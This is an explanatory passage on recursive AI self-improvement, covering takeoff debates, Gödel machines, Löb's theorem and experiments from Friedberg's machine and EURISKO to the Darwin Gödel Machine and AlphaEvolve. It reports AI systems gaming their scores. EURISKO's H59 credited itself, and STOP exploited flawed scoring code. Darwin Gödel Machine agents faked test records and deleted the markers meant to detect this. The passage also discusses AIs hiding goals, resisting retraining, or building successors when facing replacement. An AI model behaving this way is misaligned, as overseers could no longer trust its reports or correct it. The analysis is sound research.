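| --- | --- |
| A small, obscure project suddenly takes over the world | Yes, or some other equally large jump in ability |
| Developers get only one chance to correct a mistaken goal | Mostly; a slower AI could also cause this if it hid its goals until it was too powerful to stop |
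| An AI that looks weak in tests soon becomes dangerous | Partly; it might have hidden its ability, or its owners might give it much more compute |
| An AI resists changes to its goals | No; it could resist when people try to retrain it |
| People gradually hand control to many AIs and cannot get it back | No |
| Somebody uses AI to build weapons or seize power | No |

Self-improvement could still make each of the last three worse by producing more capable systems sooner. Besides doubting the explosion, Hanson thought it far from obvious that capable AIs would become agents with goals of their own, or that owners who tested and monitored profitable systems would miss a radical change in the systems' values. Someone who shares those doubts will also be unconvinced by the arguments that don't depend on an explosion.

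### The return of the idea

A gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The article discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, measured by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

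By 2025 self-improvement was again central to the debate, now in the form of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. Such a system writes code, runs experiments and helps train a successor, as human researchers do, and it doesn't need to understand its own weights to do this. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a company that uses AI to speed up its research until it develops superhuman AI.

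Some people still thought a small team's system could quickly go from unimpressive to superintelligent. In June 2025, Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that such scenarios had been common a decade or two earlier. He thought one could still happen if somebody discovered a new kind of AI that learned more like the brain does.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objected that *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both rested on the same chain of reasoning from Good and Bostrom. He wrote that nobody had ever seen a system keep improving itself without human direction, that people had devised every major design of the previous three years, and that each gain was costing more money than the last. He argued that the cost should have been falling if AI were taking over its own development.

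His point about cost is a fair test of whether an intelligence explosion is already under way, but a weaker test of whether one could start later. He also asked for a system that improves itself without human direction, but automated AI research can speed up progress long before it reaches that stage. His evidence ends in November 2025, before AI companies published most of their measurements of how much their own systems were helping with AI research.

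Automated AI research is more like UberTool, the company Hanson invented to show how implausible the plan was, than like the AI Yudkowsky imagined being built in a basement. Like UberTool, an AI company can use its best system for its own research before selling it. Engelbart's team had a few big insights but lacked the thousands of small ones it also needed. An AI company can use thousands of copies of a system to look for small insights, though each copy needs computing power and many of the ideas will need to be tested by experiment.

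## What a program can prove about its own rewrite

An experiment shows only how a new system behaved during testing. That may be enough for a company that checks every model before using it, but Yudkowsky's seed AI would rewrite itself repeatedly with nobody checking. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of ruining the program or its goals, the chance of this happening at least once in a thousand rewrites is about 63%. Some researchers therefore wanted a program to prove that a rewrite was an improvement before making it.

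### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The starting program has two main parts. One deals with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites and for proofs that they are useful. The program also contains axioms, the statements that its proofs can take for granted. They cover:

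- what each instruction does to the computer's memory
- rewards and costs, such as the cost of bumping into an obstacle
- what the designer knows about the environment
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of digits
- the contents of memory at the start, including the program itself
- the utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

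Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own text, and the same trick lets a program contain a full description of itself.

The machine improves itself in these steps:

1. The searcher writes a candidate, a short program that would change some or all of the machine's code.
2. It tries to build a proof about the candidate. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so an invalid proof can't get through.
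3. If the proof ends in the right kind of statement, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, the machine runs the candidate. This may replace anything in the program, including the proof searcher.

With u for the utility function, a target theorem has the form

u(run the candidate at time t) > u(carry on without it at time t)

"Carrying on" includes searching for other candidates, so the inequality would be false if waiting for one of those had higher expected utility. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal". He means that making the rewrite is a better decision than continuing to search, given the machine's axioms, utility function and current searcher, not that the new program is necessarily the best one possible.

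His proof also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false, so if the designer has described the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts with a very general learning method that needs an enormously long set-up phase before it does anything useful. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. It may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the brief time the change takes.

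Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. One reason is that the axioms have to describe the environment well enough to support proofs about future rewards. A designer could do this for a chessboard, but nobody knows how to do it for a hospital or the internet.

The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher shares its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and each extra binary digit in a program's length halves its share. A program 100 digits long gets about one step in every 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the searcher could take 40 trillion years to reach that program's first step. The search still counts as optimal in a technical sense, because it is slower than the best method only by a constant factor, which here is about 10³⁰. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow one had found a proof that justified the switch.

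Finally, the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove is one. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry anybody, since people "cannot do much either" without a proof. This is the least convincing part of his case, because programmers improve software every day by trying a change and seeing whether it works, and they seldom prove anything.

### A parent approving a child

Even with good axioms and a fast searcher, a program has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way it does. Suppose a program, the parent, controls the valve that fills a water tank and is considering whether to hand the job to a faster program, the child. The child opens the valve only if it has a proof that doing so is safe. Both programs use the same proof system, T.

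This is a small version of a design that Fallenstein and Soares (2014), two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, analysed in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. A clever component that need not be trusted suggests an action, with a proof that the action is at least as good as a default. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the program takes the default action if the check fails.

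The parent can't go through everything the child will do, because the child will meet situations that the parent has not foreseen and find proofs that the parent would have missed. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a later paper by the same two researchers, gives the general reason: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. So the parent needs an argument that covers every case at once:

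1. The child opens the valve only if T proves that opening it is safe.
2. Leaving the valve shut is safe.
3. If T proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening it is safe.
4. Therefore, whatever the child does is safe.

The parent can establish the first statement from the child's code and the second from its information about tanks. A person would also accept the third, having good reason to believe that T proves only true things. But the parent has to prove the third statement inside T, and it usually can't.

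The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Roughly, a proof system can prove that a statement is true if the system proves it only when the system can already prove the statement itself. So if T can't already prove that opening the valve is safe in some situation, it also can't prove that opening the valve would be safe if T proved it was.

In symbols, write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the statement φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed as a statement within T. Löb's theorem is then:

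if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

Let φ be "it is safe to open the valve when the tank is full", which is false. If T proves only true things, it does not prove φ, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove □φ → φ either. If the designer tried to get round this by adding an axiom that T, with the new axiom included, proves only true things, T would prove □φ → φ, and therefore φ. With that proof, the child would open the valve when the tank is full and flood the room.

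Löb's proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be the sentence "if T proves ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ, and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. T can then reason as follows:

- Suppose that T proves ψ. T can check that proof, so it also proves □ψ. From ψ and □ψ together it gets φ. This shows that □ψ → □φ.
- By assumption, □φ → φ. So □ψ → φ.
- But □ψ → φ is just the sentence ψ, which T has now proved.
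- Since T has proved ψ, it can also prove □ψ, and from the two of them it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI". A tiling agent will approve a successor built on the same pattern as itself, and that successor can approve another, much as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

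Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can't justify switching to another one that uses the same proof system, because it can't prove that the system is consistent. It even has difficulty comparing a rewrite with carrying on as before. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so if the present system is inconsistent, the unchanged machine might find a faulty "proof" that leads it to take the best possible action. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that the rewrite is better. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which is about what follows once the machine has found a proof, but it suggests that the machine would seldom find one.

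### Ways round the obstacle

In the simplest solution that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed, each parent uses a stronger proof system than its child. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of mathematics, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₇ can approve a child that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The seventh rewrite produces a program that uses T₀, and no further rewrite can rely on this argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found more elaborate ways of avoiding the obstacle, but no satisfactory rule for self-modifying agents that act on probabilities.

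In 2013, Fallenstein removed the limit on the number of rewrites with an endless series of proof systems, each of which proves only true things and can trust the next. This trust covers only statements of a particular form, which a computer can check one moment at a time, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" for every t. Fallenstein and Soares adapted this result to agents that add up rewards over time and give less weight to later ones. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) translated their proof into causal graphs, diagrams of what influences what, and simplified the conditions it needs.

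Fallenstein and Soares show another danger of too much trust with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that a later version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent sees no need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. An agent that uses only the standard axioms can't trust its next version enough to make this argument, so it presses the button at once. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid reintroducing this mistake.

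Another approach is to give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anybody has proved or disproved them. Each statement is treated as a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with a fairly fast strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

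Many good properties follow from this one condition. For example, the method learns to give about a 10% chance to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if it has no quick way to compute the digit. More importantly for self-improvement, it learns to give its future probabilities more weight than its present ones. Roughly, its present probability for a statement, given that it will later assign the statement at least 90%, is already about 90% or more. This doesn't require a proof that its future reasoning is never wrong, so the method avoids the paradoxes of self-reference.

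Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. It also makes no decisions, so it can't choose a successor. Using probabilities doesn't remove every problem either, since Fallenstein showed in 2014 that an earlier probabilistic system fell into the procrastination paradox.

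In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched tiling proofs for agents that make decisions by choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. One kind of agent plans in advance how it will respond to everything it might observe. For every plan in which it modifies itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If the results depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it is built, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself.

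That proof is easy because the agent works everything out in one calculation and never has to trust a later version that knows more. Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that makes one decision at a time. Their simplest proof for this agent assumes that it believes its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They replace this with more detailed assumptions, but write that such theorems still have "a long way to go" before they yield much practical advice.

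### Whether an agent would change its own goals

A program that can approve a successor might still choose one with different goals. Omohundro had claimed that a system will normally protect its goals, and in 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring looked for exceptions, using idealised agents with unlimited computing power. In their "Simpleton Gambit", an agent receives an offer of the maximum reward forever if it rewrites itself as a simpleton that always takes the same action. They argued that an agent designed to collect reward would accept, since no other choice would give it more, while an agent designed to gain knowledge would refuse, because the simpleton would learn almost nothing.

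In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out more precisely when an agent would leave its goals unchanged. In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goal with the formula "return 1", which gives every outcome the maximum score.

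What the agent does depends on how it calculates the value of the future. Suppose it discounts a reward by 10% for every move it has to wait, so a steady reward of 1 a move has a total value of 10. Suppose also that it earns an average of 0.5 a move by playing properly and would earn 0.1 if it no longer cared about chess.

| How the agent judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
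| --- | --- | --- |
| By whichever goal it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| By its present goal, but assuming it will go on playing as before | 5 | 5 |
| By its present goal, and expecting to play worse after the change | 5 | 1 |

The agent in the top row makes the change. The agent in the middle row is indifferent and might make the change by accident. Only the agent in the bottom row has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal agent of this kind avoids modifications that would change its behavior. It can still make harmless ones, such as speeding up its calculations.

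The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that changing itself doesn't affect its beliefs about the environment. In 2020 Jakub Tětek and colleagues showed that the result fails for agents that plan imperfectly, and that their performance can get exponentially worse once they can modify themselves. The agent in the bottom row would also protect a goal that its designer set by mistake.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

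In "AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve" (2024), law professor Peter Salib argued that these difficulties would give an AI the same reason to fear an improved version of itself as people have to fear a much more capable AI. If it couldn't guarantee the successor's goals, the successor might destroy it or use the world's resources for something else. Salib concluded that many AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reason not to. On this view, the drive to protect goals works against the drive to self-improve, both of which Omohundro described.

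The argument is weaker for small changes than for large ones. An AI could move to faster chips or tidy up its code with little risk to its goals. It might also solve the problem of passing on its goals before people do, especially because it could experiment on copies of itself.

A cautious AI might also take a large risk if its prospects were poor without a successor. Suppose it thinks it has a 5% chance of achieving its goal as it is, because people are about to replace it or a rival is about to overtake it. Building a successor with a 30% chance of achieving the same goal would be a good bet, even though the successor would probably fail. People are already in a similar position, since companies are building more capable AI even though many people believe no one can yet guarantee its goals.

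Salib's argument also applies only to an AI that has lasting goals, considers what a successor would do to them, and can choose whether to build one. An AI system that writes training code because an engineer asked it to may not meet any of these conditions. If such a system refused, the company could retrain it or use a different one.

Conitzer analyses the same kind of choice for two companies or countries deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each gains 1 by starting its own process, and each process does expected damage r to both sides. If r is 3/4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 it would get if neither started. If r is 1/4, both gain when both start. If r is 3/2, neither has any reason to start, since the damage to the side that starts is greater than its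 gain.

That calculation assumes that two processes do twice as much damage as one. Conitzer also considers the opposite assumption, that either every such process ends in disaster or none does, so the second adds no risk. With r at 3/2, each side should now hold back if the other does. But if the other goes ahead, joining in yields −1/2 and holding back yields −3/2. He compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Once one of them lights a candle, the other may as well light one too, though both would be better off in the dark. He thinks that people in this position ought to be able to agree on the safer course.

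The game assumes the players know r, and Conitzer doubts that anybody does. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event held by the safety organisation FAR.AI that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of present AI, others an AI that ran its own factories and robots, and others one whose thinking people could not follow.

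Many people hope to make the process safe by having AI do AI safety research. Conitzer calls fully automating this research close to a contradiction, because people would still have to build the AI that takes it over, and they would have to get that last piece of safety work right. They would face the same problem as the parent, also without a proof that they had got it right.

### Trained networks

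*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the mathematics of self-reference to the language models behind chatbots. It starts from von Neumann's work on machines that copy themselves, which need a description of themselves to work from. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, but that those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lasting self-improvement has a similar threshold, and that a system must be able to simulate its own workings and choose what to change in order to cross it.

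They prove that a program with this ability can exist, and that in a certain technical sense it is equivalent to a Gödel machine. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. A rewrite might first run some other program and, when that has finished, do the old job slightly better. This rewrite is an improvement only if the other program finishes. A method that could judge every rewrite could therefore tell whether any given program will ever finish, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. But a system only needs to find some good rewrites, and engineers often prove useful facts about particular programs.

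Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that present language models have the full ability. A model can describe and criticise its own answers to some extent, but it has only partial access to its own workings. They call this "quasi-introspection". A model without the full ability can still help to train a successor, as human researchers do.

The older theorems are only indirectly relevant to such models. Löb's theorem limits a system that requires proof before it acts, and a neural network has no such requirement. So the theorem doesn't prevent a network from helping to build a better one, just as it doesn't prevent people from doing so. Fallenstein and Soares never expected real systems to reason about the outside world by formal proof alone, though they thought an AI might use proofs when it needed to be very sure of something about a successor's code.

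Anyone with a neural network's weights can list them exactly, so axioms describing the starting state would be long but possible to write. The utility function is much harder to write, because nobody has a formula for "gives good medical advice" or "has the same aims as the last model". Without such a formula, there is no target theorem to prove.

Developers therefore test a new model instead of proving things about it. Programs that rewrite their own code now do the same, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces his proofs with tests. The chess agent's bug is still a useful warning for these systems. If a program can change its own tests, it may be easier to raise its score by weakening the tests than by getting better at the work.

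## Experiments with programs that rewrite programs

Long before anyone designed a program that would prove that its changes were worthwhile, researchers built programs that tried changes and kept the ones that worked.

### Random changes to machine code

In the summer of 1957, Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, ran an early experiment of this kind on an IBM 704 computer in Poughkeepsie, New York. He wanted to know whether a machine could learn a job without being told how to do it. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported the experiment in January 1958.

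Friedberg had the 704 imitate a much simpler computer, whose program consisted of 64 instructions of 14 binary digits each. That allows 2⁸⁹⁶ different programs, a little below the range Turing had given for the search in 1948. For each of the 64 places in the program, a learning procedure kept two rival instructions, one in use and one in reserve. It worked like this:

- It gave the program a very simple task, such as copying a binary digit from one place to another, and checked the result.
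- If the program succeeded, the instructions in use gained credit.
- If the program failed, the procedure compared the records of two rivals and used the one with more successes. Every so often it replaced an instruction with a random one.

The program could change completely, but the tasks and the procedure for giving credit stayed the same. Friedberg described the results as a limited success. On one of the simplest tasks he could think of, the program failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded. By the same odds, a job that combined two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, or perhaps a million hours of computer time.

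Minsky reported in 1961 that the machine had taken about a thousand times as long to find a working program as pure chance would have. The trouble was that an instruction is seldom good or bad by itself. Suppose one instruction copies a digit into slot 9 and another copies slot 9 to the output. Each is useless without the other, so a procedure that grades them separately may throw away half of a good program. Changing one instruction at a time also kept the search close to programs that had already failed.

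Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the procedure in the second part of *A Learning Machine*. They found that it helped to split a problem into parts and have the machine learn them in order of difficulty. They also compared machines with and without grading of single instructions, and concluded that grading could help. Minsky disagreed. The improved machine still did slightly worse than chance, and he thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random. He wanted the machine to beat chance before anyone said that its learning mechanism worked.

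### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to suggest which changes were worth trying. His program AM, completed in 1976, started with 243 heuristics and some concepts about sets. In an example from *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), if some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, AM defined the overlap as a new concept. It found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, looked for numbers that had only such factorisations, and so arrived at the prime numbers.

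AM eventually stopped finding much of interest. Lenat thought this was because it kept using its original heuristics in new fields that needed their own. His next program, EURISKO, therefore treated a heuristic as another kind of concept, which other heuristics could examine and change.

EURISKO could also change the categories it used to describe concepts, and even the code that decided what it should work on next (Lenat, 1983). At first, it could modify any part of itself. Each concept had a "worth" score, which EURISKO raised or lowered according to how useful the concept had been.

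One of EURISKO's heuristics recommended generalising any rule that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied this to a heuristic called H12, which applied only when several conditions were all true, and made a version that needed only one of them to be true. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After recording how well these rules performed, it permanently kept one that prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. On a very small scale, this was improvement in the ability to improve, since EURISKO had gained a rule about how to write heuristics.

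EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and each ship had about 50 features to choose. The game's designers had calculated that the best fleet would have about 20 huge ships. Lenat gave EURISKO a similar fleet to start with. The program made changes, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for designing ships.

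By the 1981 national tournament, EURISKO had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 ships destroyed 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost five. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

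Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each ship 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that such findings might be little use to a real navy. But when the organisers changed the rules for 1982, many of the old designs became illegal or useless, while the more general heuristics still applied. One of those heuristics was to choose solutions that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. EURISKO used it to design a new fleet and won again.

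Lenat contributed heavily to these wins. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computer time on the game, mostly overnight, and each morning he reviewed its work, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

### Cheating and breakdowns in EURISKO

One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture. Lenat could not see why H59 was rated so highly until he watched it run.

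This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any safeguard that Lenat put in the code. He eventually added a small section of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Samuel had foreseen the problem in his checkers program and had taken a similar precaution by fixing the weight on piece advantage.

Another heuristic said that all heuristics written by the machine were terrible and should go. Fortunately, EURISKO deleted that one among the first.

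EURISKO also had descriptions of about half of its own functions and sometimes made useful changes to them. For example, it found that a quick test for whether two things were identical could sometimes replace a slower test for equality. But most of these substitutions caused errors, as did all its attempts to change the code that controlled its own work. Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable balance, in which almost any random disturbance breaks something.

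### Why the discoveries ran out

EURISKO did much worse in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that people had already explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly, but he also suspected that the way EURISKO represented knowledge was part of the problem.

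In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) emphasized the way AM represented concepts. It described each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small change could turn the code for "a set of sets" into the code for "a list of lists", another meaningful concept. But as AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes seldom produced anything sensible.

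Heuristics had the same problem from the start, because some had conditions or actions more than a page long. Lenat and EURISKO gradually divided them into smaller parts, each with its own purpose, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce good heuristics again. But to keep finding good heuristics, EURISKO also had to invent new kinds of parts, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

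Haase, who rebuilt much of EURISKO at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified a related problem, which is that a discovery program can continue only if it can use its discoveries as material for further ones. AM had invented numbers with a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. The results had no structure for the heuristic to work on, so it never produced anything again.

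By 1987 Lenat had another explanation. He and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that the programs really lacked "a massive fraction of consensus reality", meaning ordinary knowledge about the world. Lenat was already trying to supply that knowledge through the Cyc project, which Hanson later defended against Yudkowsky.

In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) complained that nobody had properly tested these explanations. He suspected that AM's methods of combining concepts produced a lot of interesting mathematics with or without clever heuristics. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had found some support for this by trying combinations systematically. His program rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms without changing the code inside a concept. If Dietterich was right, AM's early success was not good evidence that heuristics would lead to continuing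 discovery.

### A language model as the programmer

Most random changes to a program break it, and Lenat had spent years finding a form of code in which they did not. Language models avoid much of this difficulty. They are trained on an enormous amount of human-written code, so the changes they generate usually make sense.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), the program under revision was an "improver", a short piece of code that asks a language model for better versions of some other program and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

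Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and û is a formula for scoring improvers. Each improver receives its own code and produces the next improver. The language model's weights and the scoring formula stay fixed.

The formula measures how much an improver raises the scores of ordinary programs, on the assumption that an improver good at this will also be good at improving itself. With GPT-4, the strongest model OpenAI then offered, the improvers got better over several rounds and reinvented known search methods, such as keeping a population of solutions and combining the best. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they tended to get worse. One of the better improvers also beat the original on five kinds of task that had not been used to choose it.

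Like H59, one of STOP's solutions gamed its score, exploiting a flaw in the scoring code to reach an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%. According to the paper's abstract, the method is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands. The agent started with only a few simple tools, and a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, did its thinking. The system then repeated these steps:

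1. It chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants.
2. The parent studied a record of tasks that it had failed, suggested a change to its own code and wrote it.
3. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks.
4. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive. The system discarded it otherwise.

The archive kept mediocre agents as well as the best one, because a change that brings no immediate benefit may make a later improvement possible. This also reduces the risk of getting stuck, as Friedberg's machine did, with a program that no small change improves.

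After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose between them. One run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

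The agents could change their own code but not Claude's weights or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The experimenters tested whether the improved agents were also better at making improvements by running a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. That version reached 39%, so having the improved agents write the changes seems to have helped. Another version, in which each new agent replaced the one before, reached only 23%. The archive, which people had designed and the agents could not change, therefore made a bigger difference than self-improvement did. These comparisons rest on very few runs because each was so expensive.

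The best agent also beat the original when both ran on a different language model, and changes chosen for their results on Python tasks helped with tasks in other programming languages.

Some agents cheated. They were supposed to test the code they wrote, but one faked the record of a test it had never run and then treated the code as sound. The experimenters set the system to work on this problem, using markers in the record to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. Like Lenat, the experimenters discovered this because they could read what the program had done.

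### Making the improver editable

Later systems tried to remove some of the fixed parts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its "clade", the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 45% but its descendants average 43%, while another scores 40% and its descendants average 50%. A system that picks parents by their own scores would choose the first, but the second is the better ancestor. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's inventors found that an agent's own score was often a poor guide to how well its descendants would do, which undermines the assumption behind both STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

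Other systems let an agent rewrite the procedure it uses to make changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as examples and credits them with gains in more than one field. Some of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine also worked on Hyperagents. Its agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance, and both remained useful when transferred to a different kind of task. That is better evidence than a high score on the original task that the agents had become better at making improvements, although the underlying language model still did not change.

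### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on almost any problem for which a computer can score the answers. Users supply a program and the scoring code, and mark the parts of the program that may change. Gemini models suggest changes, and the system keeps a varied collection of the best versions to build on.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 grids of numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method, known since 1969, needed 49. Another of its programs, which assigns jobs to Google's computers, recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. Genewein and colleagues also mention improvements to the circuits of production chips.

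It also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip, which Google was using to train Gemini. The new version ran 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures suggest that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so an AI system had helped to train its own successor. But finishing the training 1% sooner does not make the next Gemini better at writing kernels unless Google uses the time saved to train it longer. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said each cycle of improvement took months.

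### Agents that tune training

A more direct approach is to have an agent improve the way a model learns. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a small system that does this. A coding agent could rewrite a single file, which contained the design of a small language model and its training code. The data and the test stayed fixed, and every experiment lasted five minutes. The agent kept a change if the model got better at predicting text.

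Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a small model that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped. The helpful changes also worked on a model twice as deep. Together they cut the training time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent relied on a far larger commercial model, which the experiment did not change.

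Five-minute experiments are easy to repeat, so an agent can try almost anything and average out the effects of luck. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that attempted a task requiring much more computation. It adjusted the post-training of a Nemotron model from the chip company Nvidia, aiming to score well in a public contest on logic puzzles. Post-training is the later stage of training that teaches a model to do particular tasks well. The model has 30 billion weights, about 240 times as many as the smallest GPT-2.

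In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same training code, which people had written and checked. One left the code unchanged to show how much scores varied by luck, and the other seven tried changes to the data or the training method. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the plan for the next round, under rules it could not alter. No round built directly on the winning code from the round before. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialist agents that handed unfinished work to each other, but so many accidental differences built up that the researchers could no longer tell which changes had helped.

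The system tested models on its own set of puzzles and also checked their scores on the contest's public leaderboard:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents greatly improved the system's results on equations, its weakest subject. The internal score rose sharply, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The planning agent then switched from requesting higher internal scores to requesting changes that might lower them but raise the leaderboard score. This worked, and the final model came eighth out of about 4,000 entries. The best human entry had scored 0.87.

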